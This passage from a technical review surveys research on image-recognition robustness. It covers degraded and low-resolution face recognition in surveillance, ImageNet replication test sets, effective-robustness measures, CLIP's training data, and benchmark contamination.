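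Data augmentation and scale have since brought large gains. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on blends of altered pictures and on pictures distorted by other networks. This lowered its error score from 76.7% to 53.6%, with almost no change in accuracy on sharp pictures. In 2019, Xie and colleagues trained a much larger network with 300 million extra unlabelled photographs, and it scored 28.3%. On sharp pictures it made about 27% as many errors as AlexNet, so its advantage over AlexNet was nearly the same on sharp and degraded pictures. The result doesn't separate the effect of network size from that of the extra data.

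Small differences between ImageNet-C scores mean little, because research groups have used slightly different versions of the test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, found that results on 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones, so tests on such small images cannot replace ImageNet-C. The loss of resolution in ImageNet-C is also mild compared with that in distant surveillance. Its strongest pixelation reduces a 224-pixel-wide image to a quarter of its width, or 56 pixels.

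### Five collections of poor face images

TinyFace consists of faces that were small in their original photographs, typically about 20 by 16 pixels. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) lists TinyFace as having 169,403 images and 5,139 labelled people. QMUL-SurvFace uses surveillance images for both the probes and the gallery. IJB-S has 398 surveillance videos and 202 people. SCface pairs mugshots of 130 people with pictures from surveillance cameras 1.0, 2.6 and 4.2 metres away, so it tests poor cameras more than long range.

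BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme, collects footage from long distances and high viewpoints. Its test compares 5,435 clips of 260 people with a gallery of 86,958 photographs of 615 people taken under controlled conditions.

The table compares two designs' recent scores on four of these collections with their scores on higher-quality images. One design is from Narayan and Patel, and the other is from *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026).

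| Design | Test | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilaver and Riggan | Labeled Faces in the Wild | Pairs judged correctly | 99.8% |
| | TinyFace | Rank-1 accuracy | 76.0% |
| | QMUL-SurvFace | Rank-1 accuracy | about 20% |
| | QMUL-SurvFace | Enrolled people found when 30% of unenrolled people trigger a match | 14.7% |
| Narayan and Patel | IJB-C | Same-person comparisons accepted at a false match rate of one in 10,000 | 95.3% |
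| | BRIAR | Same measure | 42.4% |
| | TinyFace | Rank-1 accuracy | 76.2% |
| | IJB-S | Rank-1 accuracy | 44.8% |
| | IJB-S | Enrolled people found when 1% of unenrolled people trigger a match | 14.9% |

Resolution does not explain all of these gaps. Random guessing gets half the pairs right in Labeled Faces in the Wild, while a TinyFace search involves finding the right person in a gallery of about 157,000 images. The IJB-C and BRIAR scores are easier to compare because they use the same measure. However, Narayan and Patel tuned separate versions of their network for BRIAR and TinyFace, and the IJB-C score comes from the TinyFace version. Air turbulence and steep angles also degrade the BRIAR clips.

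Small models for phones do worse. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracy of 46% to 50% on TinyFace for its four models. Part of the difference may come from how each team aligned the faces. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) reports that alignment can change TinyFace scores by tens of points.

### Where accuracy starts to collapse

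Narayan and Patel also shrank the images in several standard face-pair tests, leaving the people and poses unchanged. In a standard crop, the distance between the eyes is about a third of the image width, so the columns below correspond to eye distances of roughly 30, 10, 5 and 3 pixels.

| Test | 96 × 96 | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 80.8% |
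| CFP-FP (frontal against profile) | 96.7% | 94.8% | 80.9% | 62.4% |
| AgeDB-30 (photographs 30 years apart) | 96.3% | 92.5% | 70.5% | 56.2% |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes below 32 pixels, and it is much larger when the two photographs already differ in pose or age. At 16 by 16 pixels, the network makes errors on 4% of the pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild but on 19% of the pairs that match a frontal photograph with a profile. A test that used only easy frontal pairs would suggest that 5 pixels between the eyes are nearly enough to match faces.

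These accuracies are also limited as a guide to practice, because such tests usually set the match threshold using other pairs from the same test, which have the same resolution. If shrinking the images lowers all the scores, the threshold falls too, whereas a deployed system uses one threshold for every image it receives.

### Searching a gallery with a degraded probe

In July 2026, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues measured how blur and low resolution affect face searches in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They took 2,123 good mugshots and made three degraded copies of each: one blurred, one shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels (about 6 pixels between the eyes) and one shrunk to 14 by 14 (about 5). They searched nine galleries with all four versions. The galleries held between 2,500 and 12,926 people, with one to four photographs per person. They ran every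 search twice, once with the person enrolled in the gallery (a mated search) and once without (an unmated search).

Pangelinan and colleagues used AdaFace, a matcher designed with poor images in mind. Lower resolution pushed the scores of mated searches down into the range of unmated ones. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error fell from an average of 0.49 for the original photographs to 0.37 at 18 by 18 pixels and 0.32 at 14 by 14. The researchers compared a fixed threshold of 0.495, set on good images, with this ideal threshold, which nobody could know in advance.

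Another method uses no threshold. Ten copies of AdaFace, trained from different random starting points, each search the gallery, and the system accepts the probe as enrolled only if all ten rank the same person first. Every copy should usually rank the right face first for someone who is enrolled, while the copies tend to find different lookalikes for a stranger. The table gives the results for the gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each.

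| Probe | Method | Enrolled people accepted | Unenrolled people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| | Ideal threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| | Agreement of ten | 100% | 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 | Fixed threshold | 33.0% | 0% |
| | Ideal threshold | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| | Agreement of ten | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 | Fixed threshold | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Ideal threshold | 64.4% | 34.9% |
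| | Agreement of ten | 33.0% | 1.6% |

Across all nine galleries, the fixed threshold accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of mated probes at the worst quality. Lowering it to suit poor images recovered many of the rejected probes, but also matched about a third of the people who weren't in the gallery. At the worst quality, the ideal threshold returned the right person for only 66% to 84% of the mated probes it accepted, compared with at least 97% for the agreement method.

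At 14 by 14 pixels, agreement and the ideal threshold have almost the same overall accuracy when half the probes show enrolled people. Their accuracy differs more when few probes do. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 such searches and only 100 of the people are enrolled. The ideal threshold would accept 64 of those 100 and 314 of the other 900. Agreement would accept 33 of the enrolled people and 14 of the others. An investigator who follows up every match would pursue far fewer false matches with agreement, but would miss two-thirds of the enrolled people. On good probes, an ordinary threshold is the better choice.

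The study used mugshots of Black men only, and the probes lacked the odd angles and shadows of real footage. Its galleries were also small. In a gallery of millions, one stranger might resemble the probe so closely that all ten copies return that face. The ten copies also share a design and training set, so they are more alike than ten separate products would be.

### What people can recognise

Under police guidelines, a person should review the candidates that a search returns. Merino and colleagues tested whether people can do this with small faces. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots for up to 15 seconds each. They kept one picture in each pair sharp, and shrank the other and enlarged it again. Half the pairs showed the same person. To make every pair difficult, they used a face matcher's scores to find different people who looked alike and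 photographs of one person that looked different. They then ran ArcFace on the same pairs, with a threshold meant to give one false match in 10,000.

| Pixels between the eyes | People: correct | People: certainty score | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

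Merino and colleagues describe human accuracy as at chance at 10 pixels and below chance at 5. But participants could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% is the wrong baseline for guessing. The certainty score, which gives full weight to "yes" and "no", half weight to "probably" and none to "unsure", helps to correct for this. At 5 pixels the score was 70.7%, so at most 29.3% of the answers were "unsure" and at most 51% of the rest were right. People who gave an answer other than "unsure" therefore did no better than chance. At 10 pixels, the same calculation gives a range of 51% to 66%, so people may still have had some useful ability there.

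Participants' certainty fell much less than their accuracy. This gap matters more for police work than the exact point of failure, because a reviewer who feels fairly sure may approve a wrong match. Training doesn't solve the problem. Merino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best surveillance images to 45–54% on the worst.

At 5 pixels, ArcFace wrongly matched about two-thirds of the different-person pairs in Merino and colleagues' study, whereas Pangelinan and colleagues found that none of the unmated searches with degraded probes passed their fixed threshold. The two studies used different matchers, and Merino and colleagues had only 32 different-person pairs at each resolution. Both found that recognition collapsed at about 5 pixels, but their results differ on whether a fixed threshold then produces missed matches or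 false ones.

### Super-resolution can add the wrong detail

Super-resolution networks enlarge a picture and fill in plausible detail. Like the models that turn a profile into a frontal view, they estimate that detail from other people's faces, so the result can look sharp but have the wrong eyes or mouth.

Luevano and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their network to preserve identity. Its training error was

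$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_1+\lambda\left(1-\cos\big(e(\hat{x}),e(x)\big)\right)$$

where $x$ is the sharp original, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $e$ computes the embedding. The first term penalises wrong pixels and the second penalises a change of identity. On TinyFace, a strong recognition network reached 71.1% rank-1 accuracy when it received the small faces with ordinary enlargement, and 52.2% after super-resolution. Further training of the added stages raised this to 64.0%, which was still worse than leaving them out.

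In *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report better results on faces from an indoor security camera. Without enhancement, their system identified 62.6% of the faces correctly.

| Enhancement network | As released | Tuned on artificially degraded photographs | Tuned on real camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
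| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% |

Tuning on real camera images did badly, probably because the sharp photographs came from separate sessions and didn't line up with the camera images. The gains in the middle column need caution because the training set must include the 130 people in the test set. Das and colleagues say that they kept the people in the two sets separate, but the whole collection has 223 people and the training set has folders for 223. A network tuned on sharp photographs of the people in the test set may have learned to draw their faces, which it couldn't do for a stranger on a street camera. The recognition network was also older, and Luevano and colleagues suggest that stronger networks already cope with much of the damage that super-resolution is meant to repair.

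### Quality-weighted training and degraded training images

AdaFace changes how the recognition network learns. Some training photographs are too poor for anyone to recognise, and forcing a network to classify them may teach it to rely on clothing or background. AdaFace estimates quality from the length of the embedding before normalisation, scaled to a number $\hat{q}$ between −1 and 1. It then replaces the cosine score for the correct person with

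$$\cos(\theta-m\hat{q})-m(\hat{q}+1)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to that person's vector and $m$ is the margin. For the poorest images, $\hat{q}=-1$ and the formula becomes $\cos(\theta+m)$, which is ArcFace. As quality rises, training puts more weight on the hard cases, and so the hard cases among poor images count for relatively little.

AdaFace's advantage over ArcFace is small. Narayan and Patel list results for three recognition networks, each trained on the same four million photographs with different methods. AdaFace beat ArcFace on TinyFace with all three networks, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. In Dilaver and Riggan's experiment with a smaller training set, AdaFace scored 59.95% and ArcFace 60.03%. One reason may be that embedding length is a weak sign of image quality. Dilaver and Riggan found a correlation of only 0.10 between it and a separate quality score on 1,000 photographs.

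Training on degraded photographs can help more, if the degradation suits the real images. Luevano and colleagues shrank the training faces to various sizes, enlarged them again and retrained a compact network. Shrinking to 28 pixels gave the best accuracy on artificially shrunken test faces. On TinyFace, it lowered mean average precision, a measure of how high the right faces rank, from 52.6% to 49.3%, while shrinking to 56 pixels raised it to 54.7%. With a different method of aligning the faces, both settings beat ordinary training, but 56 pixels was still better. A developer who tested only on artificially shrunken images would therefore have picked the worse setting for TinyFace.

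These gains in average accuracy did not reduce the differences between demographic groups. With the threshold set on another test, the compact network's false match rate on sharp photographs was 0.74% for African faces and 0.07% for Caucasian faces. After training at 28 pixels, the rates were 1.37% for African faces and close to zero for Caucasian faces.

Few real low-resolution photographs are available for training, though they would seem to be the ideal material. TinyFace has only 7,804 for this purpose. Narayan and Patel report that tuning a whole network on them lowered its rank-1 accuracy from 72.7% to 71.3%, because the network lost some of what it had learned from sharp faces. Newer methods change only part of the network or send different parts of the face through different sets of parameters. They reach 75% to 76%, about the same as KP-RPE, the landmark method from the section on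 pose, which reaches 75.8% without training on TinyFace.

### Rejecting poor probes

An agency can also refuse to search with a poor image. It could easily check for a minimum eye distance, but choosing a good minimum is hard. ArcFace judged at least 95% of Merino and colleagues' pairs correctly at eye distances of 10 pixels and above, so a minimum of 64 would discard many usable frontal images. It would also accept large blurred images, because blur doesn't change the number of pixels between the eyes. Pangelinan and colleagues found that blurring a full-size mugshot harmed recognition about as much as shrinking it to 18 by 18 pixels. A useful check therefore needs to measure detail as well as size. Official tests of image-quality software, covered in the next part of the evidence on commercial products, examine how well such checks work.

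Siddiqui and Rafi propose keeping the poor probes but returning more candidates for them. Their system multiplies an uncertainty estimate for each probe by a constant to set the length of the list. It chooses the constant from $n$ trial searches, so that the share of lists that miss the right person, $\hat{\rho}$, satisfies

$$\hat{\rho}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

The true miss rate is then at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 trial searches and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.039, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires a rate of no more than 1.1% in the trials. On a collection of film stills, the system met a 5% target with lists of about ten images on average. The guarantee holds only if later probes resemble the trial ones, and a new camera or fog could make them differ. It also assumes that the person being searched for is in the gallery.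 If they aren't, a longer list only adds more innocent people, which is a serious risk given that poor images have already contributed to wrongful arrests.

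## New test sets and comparisons of many models

Since 2012, researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Newer models may score higher because they recognise objects better, or only because researchers kept design choices that happened to suit those images. Testing many models on new images helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### A second ImageNet test set

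Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original procedure to build ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's and showed them to crowd workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of these workers who agreed that it showed the named class. The researchers then chose pictures for each class to match the original set's mix of selection frequencies, so that the new set would be equally hard.

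Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the 65 models barely changed.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the scores well:

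$$\text{new accuracy}\approx1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with slightly more than one point on the new one. If designers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later models should have gained less on new pictures. Recht and colleagues concede that they would have missed a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. A new CIFAR-10 test set gave a similar result, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points and the best models losing the least.

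### Why the scores fell

Small differences in how Recht and colleagues chose the pictures had a large effect on accuracy. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher when they took the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower when they took any pictures with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and 11.8 points lower in the matched set. They had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so they concluded that the models generalise poorly to slightly harder pictures.

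Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, objected that the matching had made the new set harder. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a picture. In an invented example, a Flickr search returns 900 poor pictures that 60% of people would accept and 100 good ones that 90% would accept. About 36 of the poor pictures and 39 of the good ones will get exactly nine votes out of ten. On average, only 76% of people would accept these 75 pictures. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most poor pictures. If ImageNet's mix were 100 poor pictures and 900 good ones, the average for pictures with nine votes would be 90%. Matching the votes would then pair easier ImageNet pictures with harder new ones.

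When the team showed both sets to 40 new workers per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder pictures that the matching was supposed to exclude. The correction doesn't affect the finding that models kept their ranking, which is more useful for anyone choosing a model.

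### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. They trained each model on one collection of pictures, then tested it on new pictures from that collection and on pictures from a different source. The two accuracies usually fell close to a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted images})\approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on the standard test})+v$$

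where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and $u$ and $v$ depend on the two test sets. This scale stretches the ends of the range, so going from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. On reproductions of CIFAR-10, even methods much older than deep learning fell on the same line. Training for longer or on more pictures of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

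Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that each classifier has a skill $s$, and that the difficulty of a test set's pictures follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives a quantity that increases linearly with $s$. The transformed scores on two test sets are therefore both linear in the same skill, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. A harder test set lowers every score but doesn't change the order of the models.

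Miller and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers, on the condition that the shift does not depend on the models being tested. An attacker who computes a change for one model breaks this condition, so two models with equal clean accuracy can have very different robust accuracy. Random noise can also break the pattern. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

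### Other hospitals and other cameras

Researchers often use *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets split by place or time, to test image recognition on shifts in data that users actually meet. Its wildlife pictures come from camera traps, which photograph passing animals, and the test pictures come from traps that supplied no training pictures. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists 323,847 of these pictures, covering 182 species. Another dataset has 470,386 satellite pictures of 62 kinds of land use, with test pictures taken in later years than the training pictures. A third, Camelyon17, has tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, and its test samples come from a hospital that supplied no training samples.

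The satellite models fell close to a line. The wildlife models followed a line less closely. It explained 88% of the variation for models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% for those trained on camera-trap pictures alone, and the two groups followed different lines. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles prepare a model for new camera positions. That would also explain why training on ImageNet first did not change the line for satellite pictures, which are all taken from overhead.

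On the tissue samples, accuracy at the familiar hospitals did not predict accuracy at the new one. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently, and the standard test did not show which models relied on those differences. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. A hospital that chose software by its published accuracy could therefore get a model that works well on its own samples or one that does no better than guessing.

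Models that do better on the standard test sometimes do worse on other data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal. Adding more data of the same kind may make the reversal worse.

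Developers can look for warning signs without labelling new pictures. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer. Where accuracy on the original and new test sets followed a line, agreement did too, usually with the same slope and offset. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife pictures, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. Before relying on published accuracy, a hospital could run several networks on its own unlabelled samples and check whether their agreement follows a line.

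### Separating robustness from accuracy

Because a better standard score usually brings a better score on shifted pictures, a rise in the second doesn't show that a model has become more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models and defined a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what the curve predicts:

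$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The straight line from the ImageNetV2 study can stand in for $\beta$ in an invented example:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 70% | 64.2% | 5.8 points |
| B | 82% | 71% | 70.8% | 0.2 points |

Model B is still the better choice for pictures like those in ImageNetV2 because it gets more of them right. But its advantage comes from general accuracy, while something about model A's training has made it lose less accuracy when the pictures change. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted pictures when a developer adds a technique to an existing model. A useful technique should raise both effective and relative robustness. One that lowers clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy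 a little has positive effective robustness, but it makes the model less accurate on both kinds of pictures.

### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 86 designed to be more robust through adversarial training, data augmentation or changes to the network. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, almost all of these scored close to the accuracy predicted for ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Across the models trained with special methods or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond that prediction, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks.

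Adversarial training helped with some natural changes. One test used short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people, and counted a model as correct only if it got every frame in a run right. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative. On the first collection, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on this test than the ordinary version, because their loss of clean accuracy outweighed the gain in consistency across frames.

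The results were better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on this set, and its accuracy was 5.7 points higher than that of its ordinarily trained counterpart. Perhaps adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture, which a painting doesn't reproduce. The gain does not extend to ordinary photographs from a new source.

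Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and in 2020 the gains were small. The best model, trained with an extra 300 million pictures, cut the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness. Training models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, lowered their accuracy but did not change their effective robustness. The number of pictures alone evidently doesn't explain the gains.

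### CLIP and its training data

The first large gains came in 2021 with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, so it needs no training on ImageNet. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven test sets with natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

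CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. Then they trained one network on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both fell close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so the text had not made the network more robust.

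They also did the reverse, taking 15 million captioned Flickr photographs and replacing each caption with any ImageNet class name it contained. A network trained on these pictures without a language model matched CLIP-style training on the same collection. They conclude that the variety of the pictures produces nearly all the robustness, and that captions help mainly by making it practical to train on such varied pictures. Their models were much weaker than the full CLIP. The best network trained on the recovered text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so applying the conclusion to the full CLIP assumes that the same pattern holds at much higher accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP-style models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures are not robust, and that fine-tuning a full CLIP model on ImageNet reduces its robustness without removing it.

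If CLIP's gains come from its data, it may have trained on pictures more like those in the new tests. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that the usual measure treats ImageNet as the familiar test even for models trained on the wider web. When they instead predicted accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on several test sets that covered all the models' training data, the gains of CLIP-like models shrank, which fits the findings of Fang and colleagues. The wider training still helps with classifying web photographs, but it may not help as much with pictures that are rare on the web, such as tissue samples.

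CLIP may have trained on some of the test pictures or close copies of them, but this can't be the main reason for its robustness. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attributed part of this robustness to such overlap, and found that CLIP did much worse than ordinary ImageNet models under artificial changes and attacks. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the idea more directly by removing the training pictures that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own pictures do, then training new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

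### From ImageNet to practical tasks

All these comparisons test how well a model names familiar kinds of object in new pictures. In practice, developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further for a different task. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) did this with 19 networks and six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes. For networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, the table shows how much the score on each task (from 0 to 100) rose with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

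| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in microscope pictures | 0.29 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.00 |

The eye disease task still had room for improvement despite its flat result. The winners of a public contest scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. With more data, larger pictures and stronger augmentation, ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while ResNet-152, a deeper network with higher ImageNet accuracy, scored 0.890. Task-specific changes evidently helped more than using a network with higher ImageNet accuracy. The correlations behind the table are weak, between 0.05 and 0.44, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

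Earlier research had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy did steadily better on other datasets, but all 12 of those datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. *BioBench* (2025) compared 46 newer models on three ecology tasks and found that ImageNet accuracy stopped predicting the results above 75%. In medicine, *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that larger versions of DINOv3 and higher image resolution did not consistently improve results.

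### More data or larger models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the benefits of more training pictures and of larger networks. They compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Most of their tests, which they call attacks, are fixed or random distortions, such as changed colours, patterns laid over the picture, or the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The results are weak evidence of robust accuracy as measured by AutoAttack, because none of the tests uses a model's gradients.

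The error rate here is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. With data and model size considered separately, a tenfold increase in data went with a fall of 3.2 points in this rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4. But developers tend to train larger models on more data (the correlation was 0.59), so each estimate includes some of the other factor's effect. Fitting both together gave falls of 0.46 points for data and 12.5 for model size. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures would lower the error rate by only 2 points, compared with 13 when data is considered alone.

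The joint fit can't show that size itself causes the improvement, since the models also differed in design, training method and choice of pictures. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures without labels, had the lowest error rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models of roughly similar size did almost as well after training on about 155 times as many pictures, so selection may matter more than quantity. The study also doesn't compare each model with the line for ordinary models, so some of the apparent robustness may be general accuracy.

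Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on one of the overlaid patterns, using ten easily distinguished classes. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength. At the strongest setting, even the best models missed about 13% of pictures that people could identify. Each person saw only 25 pictures per strength, so the results support a gap between people and models on this pattern but give a poor estimate of its size. Training a ResNet-50 on such patterns helped it with new shapes, but not with new colours.

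### New tests in 2025 and 2026

The best models now do well on several of the older natural shifts. *DINOv3* reports that its model beats DINOv2 by 13 points on ObjectNet and 10 on ImageNet-R. The model scores 0.7 to 0.9 points below SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on ImageNet's validation pictures, but nearly matches them on ImageNetV2. Differences of less than a point near the top of the ImageNet ranking are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new pictures.

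*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) describes a way to generate harder test images. A language model adds details to captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A filter removes implausible captions, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly appears in the picture. The system then keeps the picture that is hardest for ResNet-50 and repeats the process up to three times. One resulting picture shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy on the generated pictures fell by about 45%, including for stronger networks that weren't used to select them.

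This drop doesn't estimate how often the models would fail in use, because the system searched for failures. Pictures chosen because one model misclassified them can also quickly become easy as models improve. Taori and colleagues found this with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The automated checks are another weakness, since a picture can contain a dragonfly even when its most obvious subject is a teacup. ObjectNet's critics raised the same problem about scenes that show several objects.

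Pictures that pass through a real camera avoid the doubts about generated images but are harder to collect. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and paper prints. They tested whether artificial corruptions, which are easy to apply, could predict which pictures a model would get wrong. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it had classified correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class after corruption. The 20% with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When they ranked pictures by the model's confidence on the clean version instead, the bottom 20% contained 58% and 36%. Artificial corruptions can therefore help a tester choose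 which pictures to photograph, even though Taori and colleagues found them a poor guide to which model is more robust.

A new test is useful only if the model hasn't already seen its pictures, which is hard to guarantee with web-scale training. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that some pictures from every benchmark it examined had leaked into large training collections. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) detects leakage in models that accept both pictures and text by testing them on altered versions of benchmark questions. The method identified models that the researchers had deliberately trained on test data, but it can't prove that a commercial model is free of leaks.

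Medical collections have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found heavy overlap between training and test data in four widely used sets of tissue images, and measured inflated scores in several published models. Removing patients who appeared in both the training and test data was not enough, because many of the remaining images in the two groups came from the same hospitals. A model can do well by relying on a familiar hospital's staining, which is the weakness Camelyon17 was built to expose.

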